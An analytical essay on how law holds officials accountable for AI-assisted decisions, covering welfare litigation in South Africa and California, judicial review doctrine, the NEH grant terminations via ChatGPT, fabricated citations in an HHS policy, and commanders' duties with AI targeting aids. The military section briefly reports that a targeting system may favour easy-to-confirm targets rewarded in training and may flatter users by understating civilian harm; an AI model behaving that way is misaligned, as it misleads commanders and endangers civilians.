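Litigation over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows that an explanation is of little use to a person who can't answer it. The government introduced the grant during the COVID-19 pandemic for working-age adults with almost no income. The grant pays R370 a month, and applicants with incomes above R624 a month do not qualify. Every month, the South African Social Security Agency compares applicants' details with government databases and checks their bank accounts for incoming money.

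This is simple automation and needs no neural network. The difficulty is that the bank check can count a gift as income. If a woman's brother sends her R700 towards a funeral, her account has received more than R624 that month, although she has earned nothing. The agency might then refuse her with a standard message such as "alternative income source identified", which is easy to read but doesn't show which payment counted against her.

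The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court over these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. It found fault with the online-only application process, the broad definition of income and the agency's use of automated checks to refuse people. It also rejected the limits on appeals, which had kept applicants from submitting new evidence.

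The rule on appeals is especially important because it limits what a person can do with an explanation. Even if the agency had told the woman exactly which payment led to her refusal, she could not have used a letter from her brother to show what the payment was for, and a second check of the same bank data would have produced the same result.

The government sought leave to appeal. In South Africa, such an application usually suspends an order until the courts have dealt with it, so the ruling did not by itself give refused applicants their money. It is best read as a contested High Court judgment, not a final statement of South African law.

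### Whether ordinary legal reasons are enough

Some administrative lawyers think governments need no special standard for AI because existing duties to give reasons already suit it. German law requires written administrative decisions to state the main factual and legal grounds. Danish law requires reasons that are truthful and specific to the case. On this view, Górski's point about judges and their neurons also applies to officials, and a duty to give reasons need not cover how a neural network works internally.

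Suppose an office refuses a woman a carer's payment because it finds that she provides 20 hours of care a week and the rule requires 35. She can dispute the figure with a diary, or argue that the office should have counted the nights. It makes no difference to her whether a clerk or a model first arrived at 20. Holding the office to the usual standard of explanation also keeps it responsible for the decision, since it has to defend the refusal in plain language and can't refer her to the model's supplier.

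Technical explanations often serve her worse, because she could hardly dispute how many points her address added to a risk score. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) argue in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that being able to interpret a model is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. An official explanation also has to connect the decision to the law, so that the person and any later reviewer can test it.

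*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of the duty to give reasons in EU law, finds that the existing rules are a useful starting point but leave several matters unclear when EU bodies rely on AI. It also concludes that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

The ordinary standard works well when the reasons are facts that the person can dispute, but not when the reason is the score itself. If a letter refuses someone because she presents "a high risk of non-compliance", she cannot answer it unless she knows what the risk is based on. Discrimination in how an agency chooses people can also go undetected under this standard. The restaurant owner whom a model picked for a tax audit could receive a penalty notice with flawless reasons about his late returns and never learn that the model had skipped 400 similar firms.

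People need both ordinary reasons for a decision and information about any AI system involved. The reasons let them dispute the result on the facts of their own case. Knowing that a system was involved and what data it used lets them dispute how it assessed them or singled them out.

### Checking an explanation against the statute

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system to test whether official explanations make legal sense. They applied it to CalFresh, California's version of the main US food assistance programme. When a county approves, refuses, reduces or ends someone's benefits, it must send a notice explaining the legal basis.

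The system is "neuro-symbolic", meaning it combines a neural network with formal logic. A language model, OpenAI's o1, first translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each with a citation. For example, one rule says that a household is not eligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model then translates the county's explanation into the same form, and the system adds the facts of the case. A program called a solver checks whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome can all be true. If they can't, it identifies a small set of rules responsible for the conflict.

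The researchers took 50 cases from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed, for 100 tests. In a reversed case, the county might appear to approve someone because her income was too high. The solver classified about 98% of the tests correctly, and all the errors were in the student cases.

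The system was less precise about which regulation the reversed notices had violated. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the system misses the right regulation or names wrong ones. Scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If the system always included the right regulation, a score of 0.51 would mean that about two in three of the regulations it named were wrong. A reviewer could still use such a list to narrow the search, but could not treat it as a finding against the county.

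The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a reversed outcome is an obvious contradiction. A caseworker could see without a solver that excess income is no reason to approve a claim. Real notices are more likely to use last year's limit or overlook an exemption, and the study did not test for such mistakes. It also assumed that all 50 original notices were legally coherent, so it counted any that the solver rejected as solver errors. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that the method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers.

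One case also shows that a notice can pass the check without telling the person what he needs to know. San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of $2,082, and the solver classified the explanation as coherent.

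At his hearing, the man did not dispute either amount. He said someone had told him that his unemployment benefits would not count as income. Without them, his income would have been far below the limit, so the case depended on whether they counted. The explanation the researchers tested was legally coherent, but it mentioned only "gross income" and left out the one point he wanted to contest.

The solver also doesn't check whether the regulations themselves are lawful. If South Africa's social security agency had used such a system, a refusal based on the brother's R700 could have passed, because the agency's own rules treated the money as income. A court had to consider whether those rules were lawful.

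Within those limits, an agency could use the method to catch contradictory notices before sending them, and an advice centre could use it to sort thousands of old ones. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that much of welfare law involves discretion and exceptions that formal rules can't fully capture. They also warn that mistakes in translating an explanation can lead to errors in the result. Since the same language model translates both the regulations and the notice, it could misread both in the same way, and the solver would then find them consistent.

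## What courts require of officials who relied on AI

A claimant who understands why an office refused her a benefit may still need to go to court to challenge the refusal. In judicial review, the judge usually decides only whether the official reached the refusal lawfully, not whether she deserved the benefit. Courts developed most of the rules long before AI, in disputes over ministers who had relied on civil servants, consultants or their own hunches. The same rules let a judge ask whether an official who took AI advice gathered enough information, made the decision personally, gave the real reasons and relied on real evidence.

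### Did the official find out enough?

English law requires a decision-maker to gather the information needed to decide rationally. This duty to inquire comes from a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, a borough near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. The Education Secretary doubted that it could do this in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

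The Lords ruled against the minister. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure would be satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

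Later courts have kept the duty modest. In 2014, a group that included distant relatives of Richard III argued that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely about where to rebury the king. The High Court rejected their claim, holding that public authorities should mainly decide for themselves what to look into and how far to go. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1947 case. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wide discretion.

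Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the official must inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. How much the official must find out about the system's suitability and reliability depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on its advice. To choose which files an officer should read, the benefits office whose fraud flags were mostly wrong would need to know little about the flags. But if it stopped payments because of a flag without asking what share of its flags were correct, it would struggle to show that it had acted rationally.

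In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality when it used facial recognition in public places. Although nobody had shown that the software was biased, the force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data because the data were commercially confidential, but the court held that the police still had to check in some other way.

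Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law*, wants the duty to inquire to be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is enough and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already require more. What an official needs to know depends on the circumstances, and heavy reliance on a system can make information about its reliability essential.

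The two approaches would often, but not always, lead to the same result. Suppose that office had asked, and had then relied on its supplier's true but misleading figure of 94.9% accuracy to stop payments. Under the existing standard, the judge would have to decide whether any reasonable authority could have been satisfied with that figure. Since many sensible people would misread it the same way, the office might win. Under a more searching review, the judge could directly find that the office plainly didn't know enough to cut off someone's income.

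Huq is probably right that English judges can handle most cases without a new test. But letting an authority decide how far to inquire makes sense only if it can tell roughly what it doesn't know. The Education Secretary could easily have seen that he needed to ask how the council would manage without its teachers, but an office with no statistician may not know to ask how many of its flags are wrong. That is a good reason to prefer Craig's approach when someone could lose their home or livelihood because of a decision, even though judges would have to assess more technical evidence.

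Once a judicial review is under way, English authorities have a duty to tell the court candidly how they reached the decision. This duty helps only claimants who already suspect there is something to challenge.

### Did the official decide personally?

An official may know a system well and still leave the decision to it. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. Under the plan, a Google cloud service would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign and issue the decision if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would revise the decision, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

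A person can read about 1,250 words in five minutes, while the transcript of a one-hour hearing would probably run to about 9,000. A referee who had conducted the hearing might recognise a sound draft in that time, but one who hadn't could do little more than read it. The procedure also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, since a referee who agrees only has to sign.

A mistake could be hard to undo. Suppose a claimant testifies that she did not quit her job, but the transcript omits the word "not". The AI system drafts a ruling that she left voluntarily, and the referee signs it. A Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so it would defer to a finding of fact that no person had really made. Pasquale cites press reports in which experts worried about this kind of case because of that limit on the court.

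Pasquale argues that officials can't delegate the thinking behind such decisions. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women objected that the bridge threatened a sacred place, but did not want to disclose their reasons publicly. A statute required the responsible minister to consider the representations he had received, but he relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but did not accept that he could simply adopt their view of what the documents were worth. Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations.

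In 2017 the same court set aside a minister's cancellation of two men's visas. The minister had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases, and Pasquale notes that the papers ran to more than 700 pages, which would have left less than four seconds a page. Pasquale wants the minister to consider personally the arguments that could decide the case, though he thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every page. He also accepts that some decisions are simple enough to automate, such as fining a driver caught on camera running a red light.

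The Australian rule is useful to claimants because it doesn't depend on how AI works. People wrote the summary in *Tickner*, but a minister who relied entirely on a language model's summary would be in the same position. Pasquale also argues that generative AI merely predicts the next word and lacks the experience that lets a human clerk understand what a refusal would mean to someone. A claimant doesn't need to persuade a judge of that if she can show that nobody with the power to decide her case looked at her evidence. *Tickner* is limited mainly because the court was interpreting a statute that required one particular minister to consider the representations, so it would help less where the law lets an agency's staff share the work.

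British and Australian courts can also overturn a decision if the official unlawfully "fettered" their discretion, for example by following a policy of accepting every score above 80 whatever the claimant said. Pasquale, citing the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, notes that the United States has no equivalent doctrine. In 1936 the US Supreme Court said in a dispute over stockyard charges that "the one who decides must hear". But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that judges should not question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. American judges have since focused mostly on the explanation an agency gives.

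Proving that an official didn't think is difficult in any country. Pasquale discusses "thoughtfulness audits", a proposal the law professor Adam Samaha considered but had doubts about. Auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and find a way to detect it, and the people with the power to order such audits may not want them. The best evidence that nobody read a decision carefully may be a mistake that any careful reader would have caught.

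Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) describes how Quanta Logistics, an Indian company, challenged an order that the Commissioner of Customs in Mumbai had made against it in August 2026. The company said that the commissioner had used AI without any independent thought, and that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order did not appear in any law report or database. It had asked the commissioner's office for copies and received none.

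On 30 October the Bombay High Court quashed the order by consent, after counsel for the customs authorities said that the court could do so and send the case back. The court gave the commissioner eight weeks from 5 November to decide the case again. The case went back to the same office, so the same person may decide it. The ruling is weak evidence of what Indian law requires, because it was made by consent and the court recorded the company's account without finding that the judgments were invented or that anyone had used AI.

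The case shows that a reason is much easier to challenge when the public can check it. Supreme Court judgments are public, so the company could search for them without the commissioner's cooperation. As Contestability points out, an importer could not look up a risk score in the same way. The importer would have to ask the customs office for the data behind the score, and the office might not have kept it.

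### Were the stated reasons the real ones?

American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1943 in *SEC v. Chenery*. Government lawyers therefore can't defend a decision with a better reason they thought of after someone sued. If an agency refuses a licence because an applicant missed a deadline, but she had in fact met it, the agency can't defend the refusal in court by saying her finances were weak. It can make a new decision based on her finances, and she can challenge that decision separately. The rule has become more important now that a language model can quickly produce plausible reasons for almost any decision.

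The reasons also have to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed he had wanted it for other reasons and then looked for a justification. Courts usually test an agency's reasons against the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. That test is worthless if the record leaves out how the agency really decided.

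The most detailed American ruling on an official's use of AI advice is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which Judge McMahon decided on 7 May 2026. The case concerned the government's termination in April 2025 of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and institutions. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, ran the process. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grants or the humanities.

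The endowment's staff had already rated each grant awarded under President Biden as low, medium or high for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects, or as "N/A" if it had none. Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE staff members, then reviewed the "N/A" grants to find more to terminate. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

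The answers were often absurd. ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as DEI. It did the same with an edition of ancient Roman laws, on the grounds that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also classified a whaling museum's exhibition as DEI because its description mentioned an "inclusive" experience. Fox added these answers to the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose which grants to terminate.

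McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to terminate grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but her opinion cites no test of it, and the prompt's wording may be enough to explain the results. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to diversity if the term is undefined. Someone could have found the problem in a few minutes by trying the prompt on a dozen grants obviously unrelated to DEI.

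Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT. When he saw the spreadsheet, he objected that some of the rationales showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to spare those grants. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed his name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the endowment. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't. McMahon concluded that someone who can't explain such choices isn't exercising meaningful authority over them.

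The letters did not give the reason recorded in the spreadsheets. One version said that the grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and had not complied with their terms. It also said that the agency was redirecting its money to the President's agenda, but it didn't mention DEI. Nobody had investigated whether individual recipients had broken their terms. A historian who received this letter could have spent weeks proving that she had filed every report on time, without learning that her grant had ended because of a one-line answer from a chatbot.

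The government's first administrative record contained 27 documents and nothing about how DOGE had chosen the grants or used AI. In December 2025 the court ruled the record incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which were the first to describe the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

In court, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government couldn't identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief that cites invented cases and then blames the software.

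She ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment, by penalising grants for a viewpoint, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also ruled that they were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the government's legal powers, because DOGE had made the decisions and Congress had given it no authority over these grants.

The court did not decide whether using ChatGPT in this way was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual standard for unreasonable decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In a preliminary ruling in 2025, it had found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed under the APA, but only to the extent that the terminations were unconstitutional. Since then, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it less clear whether a district court could hear such claims. The orders indicated that some disputes over terminated grants belong in the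 Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. McMahon left the APA claim undecided because the plaintiffs could get the same relief on their other claims.

The ruling therefore restricts the use of AI less than the facts might suggest. If McDonald had run the same prompt himself and made the final choices, the *ultra vires* ground would largely have disappeared, though the constitutional grounds would have remained. If he had instead asked ChatGPT which recipients had missed a reporting deadline, and its answers had been just as unreliable, the constitutional grounds would probably have disappeared too. The recipients would then have had to show that the process was arbitrary, a claim McMahon did not decide.

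### Was the evidence real?

An agency can give its genuine reasons and still rely on evidence that doesn't exist. *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Congress reserves three-quarters of the money for repeating projects that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. In June 2026 the department invited applications under new conditions, which required projects to teach abstinence and "body literacy", described by the department as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

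The department had cited seven articles to support its focus on body literacy. According to a declaration the plaintiffs filed, five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the department had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

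In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from implementing its new policy while the case continues. He declined to restore the plaintiffs' terminated grants for now, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to do so. He did not mention AI or find that the department had used it. The headline in the technology publication Techdirt, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), therefore goes too far.

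The doubtful citations were a small part of the judge's reasoning. He found the policy likely to be arbitrary and capricious for several reasons. Its terms were too vague to follow, and the department had told applicants not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors without explaining what that meant. The department had also given no evidence that every project should teach abstinence, and had barely acknowledged that it was changing its approach. It had reported a "near absence" of body literacy education standards nationwide, which made it hard to see what proven project anyone could repeat. The judge would probably have ruled the same way even if the seven articles had been genuine. The ruling is preliminary, however, and the government had offered little evidence in reply.

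Cooper didn't need to decide whether a chatbot or an employee had produced the citations, because an agency's explanation has to fit the evidence, and a study that doesn't exist isn't evidence. Challengers therefore don't have to prove that an agency used AI, which they often can't do without its internal files. The agency also can't excuse a false citation by showing that a person wrote it.

At the hearing, the department's lawyers tried to soften the policy by telling the judge that not every lesson had to address abstinence or body literacy, and that projects could discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way. The US District Court for the District of Columbia called these qualifications sensible but refused to rely on them, because they came from the lawyers and were not in the department's policy.

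False citations don't automatically invalidate a decision. Under the APA, courts have to consider whether an error did any harm. If an agency cited seven studies for a limit on a chemical, and five were invented but the other two were real and clearly supported the limit, a judge might uphold it. But the judge would have good reason to doubt the rest of the agency's work, and the agency could no longer defend the limit by saying it had studied the question carefully.

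An official can check whether seven articles exist in less than an hour, but checking whether they support the agency's claims takes much longer. Suppose an AI system summarises 400 real studies and reports that a treatment works for teenagers, when most of the studies included only adults. A search of a library database would find every study cited. A court would probably learn of the mistake only if an opponent had the time and expertise to read the studies.

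### Regulations drafted by AI

Federal agencies have begun to use AI to write rules that apply to everyone. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that the department didn't need perfect rules and wanted them "good enough". In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations for repeal, and aimed to eliminate about half of all federal regulations.

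To make or repeal a regulation, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final choice. The APA does not require a human to write the first draft. Staff and contractors have always drafted rules for the officials who sign them, and the Supreme Court's 1941 ruling discourages judges from asking how closely those officials read the text. On that view, a rule that Gemini drafted should survive if its published reasons are sound. Defenders of such a rule can also draw some support from Samaha, who, according to Pasquale, has argued that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified as a way to get decent decisions without using too many resources.

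Some Transportation Department staff told ProPublica that mistakes in AI-drafted safety rules could lead to lawsuits, and even to injuries and deaths. Pasquale's objection is more fundamental. The Supreme Court requires an agency to "articulate a satisfactory explanation", and he thinks the word "articulate" suggests that somebody has to think, not merely supply a rationale. Courts haven't required that. James Broughel's worry that AI could make justifications look better is harder to answer, because a judge who sees only a well-written justification may not notice that the decision was poor.

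For now, the defenders are probably right that a court won't strike down a regulation just because AI drafted it. Neither the humanities ruling nor the teen pregnancy ruling depended on the use of AI alone. Challengers may not learn that an agency used AI, because agencies can usually keep drafts and internal discussions out of the administrative record. The humanities plaintiffs obtained the ChatGPT material only after showing that the government's record was plainly incomplete.

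AI-drafted rules are more likely to fail because of what they leave out. Suppose a department proposes a new braking standard for trucks and receives 20,000 comments. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, so the department has an AI system sort them by theme and draft replies. Eleven comments from fire departments point out that the standard would make their ladder trucks unsafe on steep roads. The system files them under "cost concerns", and the final rule never addresses them. A court could set the rule aside because the department ignored an important part of the problem, even if it answered the other 19,989 comments well.

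Repealing rules with AI carries a similar risk. An agency can change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider people who relied on the old rule. An AI tool might correctly report that no statute requires a regulation, but it could easily miss that hospitals spent ten years buying equipment to comply with it. If the agency repealed the rule without considering those hospitals, its lawyers couldn't correct the omission later with a new argument, whether they or an AI wrote it.

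## What commanders must understand before acting on AI advice

The law of war largely determines what a commander must know about AI advice before acting on it. That law applies even though she may have only minutes to decide whether to order an attack, and few attacks in war ever come before a judge. By contrast, a court reviewing an agency's decision usually has months and a written record.

### The rules for an attack

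Suppose an AI system recommends an air strike on a farm depot that it classifies as an enemy ammunition store. Whether the strike is lawful depends mainly on three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm. All three are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified this treaty but accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds every country.

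Judges assess an attack by what the commander could have known at the time, not by how it turned out. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace this idea to the Nuremberg trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. His troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had judged the danger honestly on the information he had. In the 2003 *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, another tribunal asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

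The standard doesn't require a commander to know how a neural network works, just as it doesn't require her to know how a radar processes its signals. But a commander who never asked how often the system is wrong is not well informed. Trabucco and Larsen argue that she has a duty to disregard a system whose outputs keep proving unreliable, even if a directive from her superiors tells her to use it. They also expect people to demand more certainty from commanders as the technology improves, which could make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting. The wording in *Galić* might one day count against a commander who ignored a good system, since its output was part of the information available to her.

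To meet the rule of distinction at the depot, she needs to know what the system identified and on what evidence. A confidence score of 0.94 might mean that the system is right about 94% of the time when it gives that score. But it might never have been checked against results, or it might measure only the system's confidence that the shapes in an image are trucks, which farmers also own. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use if there is doubt, and to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so a score alone can't settle whether the presumption applies.

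To judge proportionality, the commander needs to know the assumptions behind the estimate of civilian harm. An estimate of two deaths may depend on the depot's workers going home at six. She also has to assess the military advantage herself, because it depends on the course of the campaign, about which the system may have no information. Destroying the ammunition matters a great deal if the enemy plans to attack tomorrow and very little if he is about to withdraw.

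Taking precautions mostly means considering alternatives. The commander should know what else her staff could check and how long it would take, and whether a smaller bomb, a later hour or a different target would achieve much the same with less danger to civilians. A ranked list of targets can hide these alternatives. If the fourth target is an ammunition truck on an empty road, she may never hear of it because everyone is discussing the first.

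### How one recommendation travels up the chain

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how AI agents might combine intercepted enemy messages, satellite images of concealed vehicles and local people's social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. If the depot tops that list, the people who handle the recommendation as it moves up the chain of command need quite different explanations.

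The intelligence analyst needs the evidence itself. She should be able to see that the satellite image is six hours old, that the intercepted message mentions "the farm" without naming one, and that three social media posts reuse the same photograph and so amount to one source. She also needs whatever the system found but left out, such as a harvest notice that would explain the trucks. She is often the last person with time to examine the image, so a mistake she misses will probably reach the commander.

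The operator plans the strike on a target and has to know what each option assumes. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, the target prepares to move, so the staff ask for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The operator has to notice that the estimate changed and tell the commander why. Otherwise, the commander might approve the new plan based on the old estimate.

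A legal adviser needs facts to apply the rules to. These include any evidence of military use that doesn't depend on the AI system, the assumptions behind the harm estimate, and whether the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire) allow the strike. Knowing which pixels led the system to classify a shape as a truck would hardly help the adviser.

The commander can't go through all of this for every target. She needs the conclusion, the best evidence against it, what her staff don't know, and whether any of them disagree. She should also know how the system performed on similar targets. By the time the recommendation reaches her, "vehicles under netting, probably military, image six hours old" may have become "ammunition depot, 0.94". Every step in that shortening may have been sensible, but she can't ask about a doubt the summary leaves out.

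A commander's superior usually can't second-guess a single strike but can look across many for problems that would be hard to see in one. If 40 of the last 50 AI-recommended strikes hit parked trucks and none hit the enemy's artillery, the superior should ask whether the system favours targets that are easy to confirm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this as a possible failure, since developers can unintentionally reward it in training. They also warn that a system may give users the advice they want, for instance by understating civilian harm that would complicate the mission.

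*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for the Brazilian armed forces that would attach to every recommendation a justification users can trace to its sources. Access to data would depend on the level of command. The paper also proposes measuring what share of recommendations arrive with a complete chain of evidence, how often people override them and how long approval takes. These measures would be useful, but nobody has built the system yet.

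### Mission command

Most Western armed forces say they practise mission command, in which a superior states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to use their initiative in choosing the means. Australian doctrine sums this up as "what not how". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though its members practise it in quite different ways.

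This freedom makes it harder for subordinates to account for acting on AI advice. Suppose a division commander intends to stop the enemy from reinforcing a town before Friday, and a brigade commander strikes an ammunition depot because the system ranked it first. She had no order to strike it, so she has to justify the strike by showing how it served that intent. The ranking isn't enough, because the system may have ranked targets by the number of vehicles it expected to destroy, and the trucks it counted may have been leaving the town. She can justify the strike only if she judged for herself that the ammunition was going to the town.

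Mission command also depends on trust in a subordinate's competence. A division commander may have watched his three brigade commanders on exercises for years but know nothing about the AI model that advises them. If all three use the same model, he may think he is getting three independent judgements when a single flaw in the model has influenced all of them.

Hepworth and colleagues object to "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates over autonomous weapons, because they think it assumes that people will micromanage their machines. They prefer "meaningful human command", which extends the logic of mission command to machines with more freedom to act. That could work well for a robot that carries supplies, but it helps less with an attack on a depot, because Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target. A commander can't meet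 that duty by giving the machine a clear intent.

Superiors can deal with part of the problem without abandoning mission command, which has always included setting rules and limits. The division commander could decide in advance for which kinds of target his subordinates may rely on AI advice, what independent evidence they need, and what they must report afterwards. They would lose a little freedom, but they would know what they had to be able to explain.

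### What current policies demand

Governments have adopted their own policies in addition to the law of attack. The policies in the table are internal rules that bind the staff of each defence ministry, except for NATO's principles, which are political commitments. None gives civilians on the ground a right to enforce it.

| Policy | What it asks people to understand or control | Does it cover AI that only advises? |
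|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Generally not |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | The relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of systems and their outputs, with "appropriate human oversight" | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent | Yes |
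| Australian policy (March 2026) | People must be able to trace the relationship between inputs and outputs | Yes |

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find targets and rank them for an operator, so the directive may cover a targeting aid built into an aircraft. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover separate software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, the kind that put the depot on the list. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software and to name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement.

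The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the existing directive as in force on 23 September. The memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't call for AI to be explainable or traceable.

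Congress might go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which is not binding, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which a superior could examine after a strike.

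The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to all AI that the department uses and are unusually specific about responsibility. Every system must have an Accountable Officer, who must document its risks and limits and pass them on to the next Accountable Officer before handing over the system. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers include capability managers and design authorities but not the commander who approves a strike, though she remains accountable for her own decision. The policy also requires traceable inputs and outputs. This probably means that someone must be able to recover what went into the system and what came out, although a literal reading would rule out most neural networks.

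The British wording comes closest of the four to entitling a commander to an explanation of a particular recommendation, because it covers a system's outputs as well as the system. The most direct wording comes from the British campaign group Article 36. In 2013 it proposed that operators should have information on "why any specific object has been suggested as a target", as Trabucco and Larsen recount. No government in the table has adopted this proposal as a rule.

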